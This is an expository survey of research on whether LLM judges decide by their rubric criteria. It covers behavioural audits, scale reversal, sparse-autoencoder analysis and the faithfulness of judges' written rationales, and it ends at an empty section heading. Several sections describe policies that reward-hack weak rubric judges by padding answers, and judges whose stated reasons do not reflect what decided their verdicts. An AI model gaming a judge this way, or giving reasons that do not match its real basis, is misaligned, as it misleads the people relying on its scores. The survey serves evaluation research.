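# Do language model judges decide by the criteria in their rubrics? Testing by intervention

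## What would it mean for a judge to follow its rubric?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts, mostly answers from other language models. Researchers use such judges when no answer key or test suite can settle whether an answer is good, as with summaries or medical advice, and paying people to read every answer would cost too much. The judge usually works from a rubric, a set of written instructions that name the properties it should decide by, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and the scale it should use. Its output, called the verdict, may be a score, a label or a preference between two answers.

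If the rubric names accuracy and the judge returns 8 out of 10, the 8 could have come from accuracy or from some other property of the text, such as its length, because the judge computes the score from the whole text. A reader will naturally take the 8 as a measure of accuracy, but whether accuracy produced it depends on the judge's internal computation.

### Judge formats and their uses

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it an absolute score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the model's reasoning written before the score. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists approximating human preferences as a key objective of both formats, which is a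 slightly different goal from applying a rubric.

Judges can also check a rubric item by item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions independently, and atomic rubrics consist entirely of yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses atomic rubrics, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

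A judge that gives a verdict on each item needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one score. The simplest rule, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, is to take the fraction of items that the judge marks as passed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … , where s is the score on an item and w is its weight. If three items weigh 5, 3 and 2, and an answer passes only the items worth 5 and 2, it earns 7 of 10 points.

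Such a sum can serve as a benchmark score or as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model (the policy) so that its answers receive higher rewards. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubric scores as rewards for medical and scientific questions that lack such a check. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer, and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A judge then applied the rubric to produce the reward, so any error in how it did so affected what the policy learned.

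### The parts of the network that matter here

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has its own running list, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it through attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, a head might carry information about a claim in the middle of an answer to the position where the judge gives its score. MLPs are small networks that transform the information at each position separately. The numbers computed at a given layer and position are its activations.

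After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. If a judge must reply Yes or No, its verdict depends on the probabilities of those two tokens. The difference between their logarithms is a graded measure of the verdict, and it can change a lot while the reply stays the same.

Researchers often treat a property of the text as a direction in the space of a model's activations. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length one, the dot product h · d measures how far the activations lie along d, and so how much of the property is present. A direction that stands for one property is called a feature. The idea that networks store information this way is a hypothesis, and a broad criterion such as accuracy may well need several directions. Researchers can look for a property chosen in advance by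 training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a language model's activations to find directions without a list of properties to look for. Its encoder turns an activation h into feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, usually far more of them than there are numbers in h. Its decoder rebuilds h as a sum, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation while keeping most strengths at zero, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The rebuilt activation always leaves out some of the original. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is strongest, so the name is an inference from examples.

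### A working definition

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which a judge's internal representation of the named criteria produces its verdict, because the rubric names them. As a working definition, a judge is causally faithful to a rubric to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. The judge represents the named property. Something in its activations tracks whether the answer is, say, accurate.
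2. That representation changes the verdict. Had it been different, with the rest of the computation left alone, the score would have been different.
3. The weight of the representation depends on the rubric. Accuracy counts for a lot when the rubric names accuracy, and for little when the rubric names only tone.
4. Properties that the rubric does not name have little weight.

The definition has a precedent in psychology. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) calls a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. The definition above also requires causation, but the cause must act through a representation inside the judge. It must also cover an instrument whose purpose changes, since the same judge may grade accuracy or politeness depending only on its prompt.

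A model's activations can contain information that its verdicts barely reflect. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1.7 billion parameters judge whether answers to science questions met individual rubric items. Its generated verdicts scored 0.443 on macro-F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. A linear probe trained on the frozen model's activations scored 0.835. Comparing the model's probabilities of Yes and No directly gave only 0.449, so badly formatted replies don't explain most of the gap. GPT-4o, a larger model, provided both the probe's training labels and the labels used for scoring, so some of the probe's success may come from properties that merely correlate with meeting a criterion. Even so, the activations contained far more information about those labels than the verdicts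 did.

The condition on the rubric rules out a judge that rewards accuracy whatever its instructions. Such a judge would look excellent under an accuracy rubric but would still grade accuracy under a politeness rubric. There is some evidence that judges depart from their instructions in this way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which critiques the assumptions behind LLM judging, cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

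The condition on unnamed properties is a matter of degree. If the rubric names completeness, a judge may legitimately treat length as evidence of it, but the condition excludes any other influence of length on the verdict. For a rough indication, one can ask a judge to score each criterion and give an overall verdict, then fit a regression that predicts the verdict from the scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of variance explained ranges from 0.10 to 0.74 across judges. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, and even a good fit would not show that the judge follows its rubric, since length could have inflated both the criterion scores and the verdict.

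### Agreement, consistency and fairness are different properties

Most checks on judges measure agreement with people. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a predictor that used only surface form, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On pairs from MT-Bench, a widely used set of human votes between answers, it matched 67.4% of the votes, where chance would give 50%. A judge that worked like this predictor would agree with people well above chance without following any rubric about accuracy. Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high. Across 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that it was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

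Consistency is easier to achieve than following a rubric, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly consistent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found LLM judges more self-consistent than human experts on a matched design. That is useful in a measuring instrument, but it doesn't show what the instrument measures. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this directly by making small edits to scientific claims. Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of edits that should not matter, such as a change of format or register. When an edit made the claim overreach its evidence, for example by deleting a hedge, they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. Three human annotators had decided which edits belonged in each group.

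Judges can still be useful. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten reasoning models as judges under several prompts and scales and considered them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. A judge's design rarely affected its accuracy, although detailed prompts lowered its leniency by 28.9 percentage points. A judge can be right in aggregate for reasons that have little to do with its rubric, and it will stay right as long as those reasons generally favor the same verdicts as the criterion.

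A judge can also be faithful to its rubric without being fair. Suppose a rubric for student essays includes idiomatic English as a criterion. A judge that applies it faithfully will mark down many people who write in a second language, and a teacher may reasonably call the outcome unfair. The fault is in the rubric, so a more faithful judge would not correct it.

### One hundred pairs of answers

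It can be hard to tell from a judge's verdicts how it reached them. In an invented example, the rubric names only accuracy, and the judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The accurate answer is longer in 90 pairs and shorter in the other 10.

An accuracy judge picks the accurate answer every time. A length judge has no representation of accuracy and picks the longer answer. Out of 100 pairs, it agrees with the accuracy judge on 90 and picks the inaccurate answer on the other 10. If someone compared the two judges on ten of these pairs drawn at random, there would be about a one in three chance that they saw no disagreement.

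Another hypothetical judge, the override judge, represents accuracy correctly in all 100 pairs but gives an answer 1 point for being accurate and 2 points for being longer. In the 90 pairs where the accurate answer is also longer, it wins by 3 points to 0. In the other 10, it loses by 1 to 2. The override judge therefore makes the same picks as the length judge, and we cannot distinguish the two by analyzing those picks.

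| Judge | Accurate answer is longer (90 pairs) | Accurate answer is shorter (10 pairs) | New pairs of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | picks accurate | picks accurate | picks accurate |
| Length | picks accurate | picks inaccurate | has no basis for a choice |
| Override | picks accurate | picks inaccurate | picks accurate |

An experimenter could distinguish the two judges by testing them on new pairs of equal length or by changing their activations. Erasing the override judge's representation of accuracy would reduce its margin on the 90 pairs from 3 points to 2, and increase its margin in favour of the wrong answer on the 10 pairs from 1 to 2. Its picks would stay the same, which is a reason to record graded scores as well as choices. The override judge meets the conditions on representation and on its effect, but fails the one on unnamed properties. Testing with only one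 rubric cannot show whether its weights depend on the rubric. Repairing the override judge would mean reducing the weight it gives to length, while the length judge would first have to acquire a representation of accuracy.

Length is only an example here, and the same arithmetic applies to confident tone, formatting or anything else that usually accompanies accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, so current models may have largely lost that bias.

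Whether a judge follows its rubric matters most when the answers it judges change. Suppose a new model writes long answers whether or not they are accurate, so that the accurate answer is the longer one in only 50 pairs of 100. The length judge and the override judge both drop from 90 correct picks to 50, although neither judge has changed. Optimisation makes this kind of shift likely. A policy trained on the override judge's score gains 2 points for writing a longer answer than its rival and 1 point for being accurate, and padding is usually easier to learn than accuracy.

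Experiments with real judges show a related pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models re-grade its answers. Among the rubric items that the weak judge newly credited at each stage of training, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The comparison used only verdicts, so it can't show which internal signals misled the weak judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on rubric scores improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unresolved. That could be because the judge responds too readily to style, or because style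 is easier to improve.

Some of what Mahmoud and colleagues observed would have happened even with a judge that followed its rubric faithfully. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three re-grading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also less correct and much less concise. In the rubrics the team analysed, 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, so even a judge that applied them exactly would have favoured answers that included more.

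## What can be learned by changing only what the judge reads?

A behavioural audit changes the text that a judge reads and records the effect on its verdict. It doesn't alter the network, so anyone who can send the judge a prompt can run one. It is a causal experiment because the experimenter chooses what to change and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. Unlike a patient in a medical trial, who either takes the drug or doesn't, the same judge can read both versions of a text, each time with no memory of the other. If the two verdicts differ by more than the judge's usual variation from run to run, the edit caused the difference.

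Observing verdicts without editing what the judge reads gives weaker evidence. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on HealthBench from the wording of the rubric item alone. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on passes and on fails, was 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.50. This could mean that the judge hardly reads the answers, but it could also happen with a judge that makes no mistakes, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If most answers miss a demanding criterion, a classifier can predict failure from the criterion alone. The team recognised this and went on to edit the inputs.

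An edit tests a judge only if one can say beforehand how it should affect the verdict. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for inspecting LLM judges, therefore specifies for every edit the cases it applies to, the expected relation between the old and new verdicts, and the checks that the edited text must pass. For example, replacing a correct dose with a wrong one should lower a score for accuracy, while rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the score unchanged.

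Changing only what the judge reads can show that a property of the text affects the verdict. Causal faithfulness also depends on how the property affects the verdict, which this kind of experiment does not measure.

### Reversing the answer and reversing the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues ran two experiments with one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In the first, they sampled 500 HealthBench conversations and took one rubric item from each. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers per item, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave usable verdicts on 493 pairs, and in 37.7% of those it passed the answer meant to satisfy the item and failed the other.

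In the other experiment, the answers stayed the same and Mistral-7B rewrote the rubric item to reverse its criterion. The Qwen judge evaluated about 1,000 pairs with answers from Gemma-7B and about 1,000 with answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Its verdict changed in 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs.

| What changed | Writer of the answers | Verdict changed as expected | Verdict changed the wrong way | Passed both times | Failed both times |
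|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Mistral-7B | 186 | 88 | 107 | 112 |
| Criterion | Gemma-7B | 168 | not applicable | 8 | 824 |
| Criterion | Llama-3.1-8B | 322 | not applicable | 31 | 646 |

The judge was somewhat sensitive to the edits. It passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, a difference of about 20 percentage points. A judge that ignored the answers would have passed both kinds equally often. But the judge scored 37.7% on the study's main measure, which isn't far above the 25% expected from tossing a coin for every answer.

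Sensitivity to the reversed criterion is harder to find. If the judge's verdicts on the original and reversed items had been independent, and it had passed each version as often as it actually did, it would have passed both versions in about 7 of the Gemma pairs and 29 of the Llama pairs. It actually passed both in 8 and 31. If the judge had tracked the reversal, a pass on one version would have made a pass on the other much less likely. The counts show no sign of this, although differences between the answers could hide a weak effect.

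How much of this is due to judge error depends on the quality of the edits. Mistral-7B may sometimes have written a medical answer that didn't meet the physician's criterion as intended, in which case failing it was correct. If Mistral produced the intended contrast in only 80% of pairs, even a perfect judge would have shown the expected reversal in only about 80%. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and say that errors in constructing the answers may have contributed. Such errors would have to be very common to account for 37.7% on their own.

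Reversing a criterion takes more care because an answer can fail both versions. Suppose the original criterion requires an answer to recommend emergency care, and the reversed one requires it to advise against emergency care. An answer that never mentions emergency care meets neither, so a judge is correct to fail it on both. Only an exact negation ("does not recommend emergency care") guarantees that every answer passes one version and fails the other. In most cases where the verdict did not reverse, the judge failed the answer on both versions, as would be expected if the criteria were loosely reversed. The figures of 16.8% and 32.2% are therefore poor estimates of how often the judge was wrong.

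Randomness adds to the problem because the team sampled from its models at temperature 1.0, where the same prompt can yield different verdicts, and had no repeated runs to measure how often that happened.

Judges have also responded more clearly to edits to the answers. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu changed increasing shares of the sentences in answers on HealthBench and WildBench, two benchmarks graded with rubrics. Negating sentences lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 and −0.55. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect, and the score often fell by a quarter only after more than 35% of the sentences had been changed. That may be a flaw in the rubrics. If nearly all the items reward an answer for containing something, as in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, a judge that follows the rubric has no reason to deduct points for padding.

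### Other edits to the rubric

Changing what a rubric requires can greatly change a recent judge's verdicts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) to grade security reports about 12 synthetic cloud systems. The team had planted every flaw, so it knew which reports were correct. Each judge answered a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was Yes. With six hand-written checks, the three judges passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports. With twelve checks that Opus had written, they passed 0% to 4.2% of the same reports. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

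A judge that ignored the wording of its checks could not have produced that difference. Sonnet caught every flaw with the six hand-written checks, but when it gave a free-form verdict without any, it passed every report that had missed a planted finding. These results support the view that the weight a judge gives a property depends on the rubric, at least for concrete checks that it can settle by looking for something in the text.

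Many rubrics also require the judge to combine several criteria. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested that step alone by withholding the answers. For each of five criteria, the judge read only whether answer A was better, answer B was better, or they were equal. It could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise it had to report a tie or a conflict. The instructions explicitly prohibited weighting the criteria or taking a majority vote.

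Six open-weight judges, running without extended reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs that had a clear winner or were completely equal. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Misreading cannot explain this, because the judges were given no answers to read. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to remove choices that depended only on position. In 577 cases a judge chose the same underlying answer both times, and all 577 choices followed the majority vote that the rule had banned.

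Reasoning almost eliminated the problem on a related test, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments across three models. Those judges could apply the rule when given both the rule and the criterion scores. A stronger reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, read actual answers with a rubric that did not say how to trade one criterion against another. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it named a winner without stating its assumption, though this broke no rule in the rubric.

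Small changes of wording can matter even when the criterion stays the same. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes *rubric-induced preference drift*, a directional shift in a judge's preferences after someone revises the rubric. The revisions looked natural, preserved the criterion and maintained performance on the validation benchmark, yet accuracy in the judge's target domain fell by up to 27.9%. A developer who tested the new rubric only on the benchmark would not have noticed the drop. Policies trained on the judge's preferences took on the same bias. If two wordings of the same criterion produce different verdicts, something in the wording besides the criterion affects the judge.

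Almost any rewrite of a rubric might change some verdicts, so an experiment needs a control edit. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, clarifying the contested clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069. Alpha measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The gain over the control edits was 0.074, so rewriting alone explained little of the increase.

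Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the team's preset criteria for an effect. The SummEval edits made the judges agree more with each other, but apparently on a reading of the rubric that the experts did not share.

### Reversing the scale

When researchers change a criterion's meaning, they have to decide how the verdict should change. They can avoid this by keeping the meaning and changing only the numbers. For example, if 5 meant excellent and 1 meant very poor, they can reverse the scale so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with seven judges on five benchmarks.

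Each reversed score s is converted back to the normal scale as 6 − s so that the two scores can be compared. A judge that rates an answer excellent should give it 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, which converts back to 5. If it gives 5 both times, the reversed score converts to 1, which rates the same answer very poor.

Some disagreement would occur without any reversal. Even at temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most probable token, the judges did not fully reproduce their own scores. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and calculated

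Δ = A(floor) − A(flip),

where A(floor) is the share of answers that get the same score in both normal runs, and A(flip) is the share that get the same score from the normal scale and the converted reversed one. The difference Δ measures how much agreement the reversal costs beyond what the judge loses by repeating itself.

On SummEval, the reversal lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for gpt-5.4. A(flip) alone doesn't show this difference, because it was 0.808 for Gemma and 0.819 for gpt-5.4. Gemma, however, reproduced its own normal scores 97.7% of the time, and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%. The drop in agreement, Δ, was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02, the team's reference for a meaningful effect, in 30. The largest drop was 0.333, for Gemma on MT-Bench, whose ten-point scale makes exact agreement harder.

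Reversing the scale made gpt-4o-mini's scores slightly noisier, perhaps because the reversed scale is confusing, but the added noise explains only a small part of the loss of agreement. The team ran the judge twice under each scale. Scores from the two runs agreed 90.2% of the time under the normal scale and 86.6% under the reversed one, but only 65.0% of the time across the two scales. Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading Δ as a causal decomposition into bias and noise.

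A loss of exact agreement is also easy to overstate, since a change of one point counts as much as a change of four. Gemma's average scores ranked the summarisation systems in almost the same order with the scale in either direction (a rank correlation of 0.963), which would be unlikely if it had often read the scale backwards. Most of its disagreements may have been small shifts. A judge could also evaluate the answer properly and go wrong only when converting the evaluation into an unfamiliar number. The score alone doesn't show whether the numerical scale affected the evaluation or the conversion.

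The effect varied with the criterion. For six of the seven judges on SummEval, it was smallest for consistency, which a judge can check by comparing the summary with its source, and largest for coherence or relevance. The team suggests that criteria are more robust when the judge has something external to check against. But they note that safety, which had fairly explicit criteria, was among the most affected categories on another benchmark.

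### Overall scores and scores for each criterion

In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma tested how well judges' scores for each criterion predict their overall scores, using four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The criterion scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores. With so close a fit, it may seem that the judges first assessed the criteria and then combined them. But the order of importance implied by the fitted weights had almost nothing in common with the order for human raters, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.20.

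A regression of the overall score on the criterion scores can have a high R² even if the judge never combined those scores. A judge could form one general impression of an essay, report it as the overall score, and then produce five criterion scores by adding independent noise to that impression. If the noise in each score has half the variance of the impression, the regression recovers 1/(1 + 0.5/5), or about 91%, of the variance in the overall score. The judge would appear to base its overall score on coherence, grammar and the other criteria without having assessed any of them separately. This is plausible, since work reviewed in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* found that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

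Damaging one trait of a text can help distinguish the two kinds of judge. Shuffling an essay's paragraphs, for example, harms its coherence but leaves the grammar of each sentence intact. A judge that assesses the criteria separately should lower its coherence score and leave its grammar score alone, and its overall score should fall by roughly the weight of coherence times the drop. The other kind of judge would lower every score or none. Bhat and Varma ran tests of this kind and concluded that overall scores can decompose neatly without being sensitive to damage to a single trait. The structure of the rubric explained about 17 times as much of the variance in how scores combined as the choice of model did, so the neat decomposition may largely reflect the form the judge had to fill in.

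### Finding properties that nobody thought to test

Experimenters edit properties that they already suspect of influencing the judge. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, instead collected verdicts and then searched for properties of the answers that predict them. They had gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview choose the better answer in each of 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences.

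The method uses an SAE but not the judges' activations. A separate model, text-embedding-3-small, turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text. The team subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained an SAE with 32 directions on the differences. gpt-5.1 described each direction from the five pairs on which that direction was strongest. To test each description, gpt-5-mini picked the answer that fitted it better in each of 100 further pairs. For 18 of the 32 directions, its choices matched the SAE's values better than chance.

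Such features can predict verdicts because a verdict depends on the text. If a judge tends to choose the more concrete answer, any good summary of the answers will contain information about its choices, even if a different model produced the summary. Predicting the choices this way doesn't show how the judge makes them. A feature labelled "concreteness" describes the answers as the embedding model encodes them. The judge might represent concreteness, or it might respond to the numbers, lists and proper names that tend to come with it.

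The SAE features predicted the verdicts modestly, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. AUC is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen pair in which the judge preferred the second answer higher than one in which it preferred the first, so guessing gives 0.50. A neural network trained directly on the embeddings reached 0.81 to 0.84, but its features were much harder to interpret. So the texts contain a good deal of information about the verdicts that the 18 readable descriptions do not capture.

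Some of the patterns would have been hard to guess. All three judges tended to choose answers that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. On legal questions from Reddit, gpt-5.1 was less favourable than the site's users to answers that suggested lawsuits or surveillance technology.

These results are correlations. For each feature, the team estimated how much the predicted chance of winning changed when the feature favoured one answer instead of the other, controlling for the difference in length. Other properties that accompany the feature could still explain the result. The study also used a general preference prompt and left out questions with an objectively correct answer, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge follows a rubric on accuracy. It is mainly useful here for choosing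 what to edit next. If concreteness predicts a judge's choices, one can write more and less concrete versions of the same answer and see whether the choice changes.

### Confounded edits and indistinguishable judges

A good behavioural audit can show that a judge does not ignore its criterion. If the criterion is accuracy, and an edit that changes only accuracy reliably lowers the score, the judge must be responding to accuracy in those cases. If a graded score never moves by more than its usual noise across many such edits, the judge isn't using accuracy there, even if its activations clearly encode it. Changing only accuracy is the harder part. Deleting a hedge, for example, can make a claim inaccurate, but it also makes the claim shorter and more confident.

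Suppose a judge gives an answer these scores:

| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7 | 8 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 7 |

In this invented example, an editor turns an accurate, hedged answer into an inaccurate, confident one. The score stays at 7, so the judge seems to ignore accuracy. Scoring all four combinations of accuracy and confidence shows that accuracy adds 3 points to hedged answers and 1 point to confident ones. Varying the two properties separately removes this confusion, but the experimenter has to know which properties to vary, and many changes of meaning inevitably alter other properties. For example, replacing a correct dose with a wrong one also makes the answer less safe and may make its wording less familiar.

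Even perfectly clean edits do not show which computation produced the verdicts. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, for example, a judge whose verdicts match the banned majority vote may not be counting which answer wins on more criteria. If each of the five criteria is scored +1 when A is better, −1 when B is better and 0 when they are equal, an equally weighted average always favours the same answer as that count. The judge could be doing either, or could be responding to how often each label appears in the prompt. Pan and colleagues therefore describe the majority pattern as a fact about outputs that does not identify an internal weighting mechanism.

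The difference can matter in practice unless two judges give the same verdict on every possible input, and no audit covers every input. Twenty properties that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, but an audit that edits each property once in one base answer tests only 20 changes. Two judges might agree on all of those and disagree on an answer that combines a false claim with a list of references.

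If experimenters have not found an input on which the judges differ, they need evidence about the computation itself to tell the two judges apart. They can get it by changing activations while keeping the text fixed, and can repeat the intervention under different rubrics to see whether its effect depends on the named criterion. A judge's written explanation is easier to get, but it is another output, and it may leave out a cue in the prompt that changed the verdict.

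## Do a judge's stated reasons show what decided its verdict?

Many judge prompts ask for a short explanation along with the verdict, usually called a rationale or a critique. Suppose a judge gives an answer 4 out of 10 for accuracy and writes that the answer misstates the recommended dose. The judge may have reached the 4 in some other way and then written an explanation to fit it. A language model can easily write a rationale that cites the rubric, whatever decided the verdict, because it has learned from its training text what a justified grade looks like and the rubric in the prompt supplies the vocabulary.

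A rationale is plausible if a reader who knows the subject finds it convincing, and consistent if its reasons would support the verdict. Neither property shows that the verdict causally relies on a stated reason, meaning that it would have been different without that reason. In the example, the dose may be wrong and a wrong dose may well justify a 4, but the judge might have given the same answer a 4 with the correct dose. Conversely, if the judge misreads a correct dose and marks the answer down for it, the rationale is wrong about the answer but correctly states why the judge lowered the score.

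A reader can check plausibility and consistency by comparing the rationale with the answer and the score. Testing causal reliance requires an experiment.

### Reasons written after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, the rationale cannot have influenced it, though the rationale may still correctly describe what happened inside the network.

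Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, check answers to medical and scientific questions against individual rubric items. The judges wrote a critique either before or after giving a True or False verdict. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then assessed whether each critique logically supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it.

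So consistency was usually higher when the verdict could not have relied on the critique. A likely reason is that a judge that has already answered False can write its critique to match, whereas a judge that writes the critique first may list a serious flaw and then answer True anyway. Checking consistency works well for catching such contradictions, but consistency is little evidence of what decided the verdict.

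A critique written before the verdict can affect it, though not always for the better. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the judges' verdicts, the verdict-first order gave the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was greatest with the smaller judge. They suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. If so, some of the critique-first verdicts did depend on their stated reasons, which made them less accurate.

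### Changing the labels and keeping the texts

One way to test a rationale is to change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose the better of two summaries of a document and explain the choice. They varied only the labels attached to the summaries. In the main comparisons, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

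Each judge made 1,000 decisions per condition. In one condition, it saw only the document and the summaries, without labels. In another, summary 1 was labeled "LLM" and summary 2 was labeled "TradML", for traditional machine learning. A placebo condition used credible-looking badges that contained no information about quality. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when the prompt asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation.

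| Judge | No labels | Source labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges split roughly evenly between the near-identical summaries when there were no labels, as they should, but three of them chose summary 1 every time when the summaries had source labels. A stated reason such as summary 1's completeness can't explain this change, because the summary was just as complete without the label.

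Even a weak influence can decide a near-tie, so these counts don't show that a label would outweigh a real difference in quality. It is also unclear whether the judges responded to the meaning of the labels. If they did, swapping the labels should have reversed their preferences. In the raw counts, all five judges still chose summary 1 at least 750 times after the swap, but in another table in the same paper, their verdicts moved towards summary 2 by 21 to 25 percentage points. These results are incompatible, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

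Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding and calculated (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the explanations written with and without labels. This score is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. They report averages of 0.75 to 0.81, which would require average cosines between about −0.5 and −0.6. Two explanations of the same choice would rarely be so dissimilar, so the reported values may come from a different calculation. The evidence that labels changed the verdicts is much stronger than the evidence about how they changed the explanations.

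Naming criteria in the prompt did not stop source labels from swaying the verdicts. When the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they rated 710 to 840 of the 1,000 unlabelled pairs as ties. With source labels, ties fell to between 76 and 215, and the judges chose summary 1 in 660 to 920 cases. The team concludes that this prompt made the judges more susceptible to the labels than the direct prompt did. But the comparison is uneven, because judges given the direct prompt already chose summary 1 about half the time without labels, and that share could rise by only about 50 percentage points.

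A stricter procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and derived its preference from the scores. Source labels shifted its choices towards summary 1 by at most 1 percentage point. The judge called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs ties, which is appropriate for summaries this similar, but a judge that always answered "tie" would look equally robust to the labels. The procedure is meant to make the verdict depend on the notes, and editing the notes would test this directly.

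### Flipping entries in a filled-in rubric

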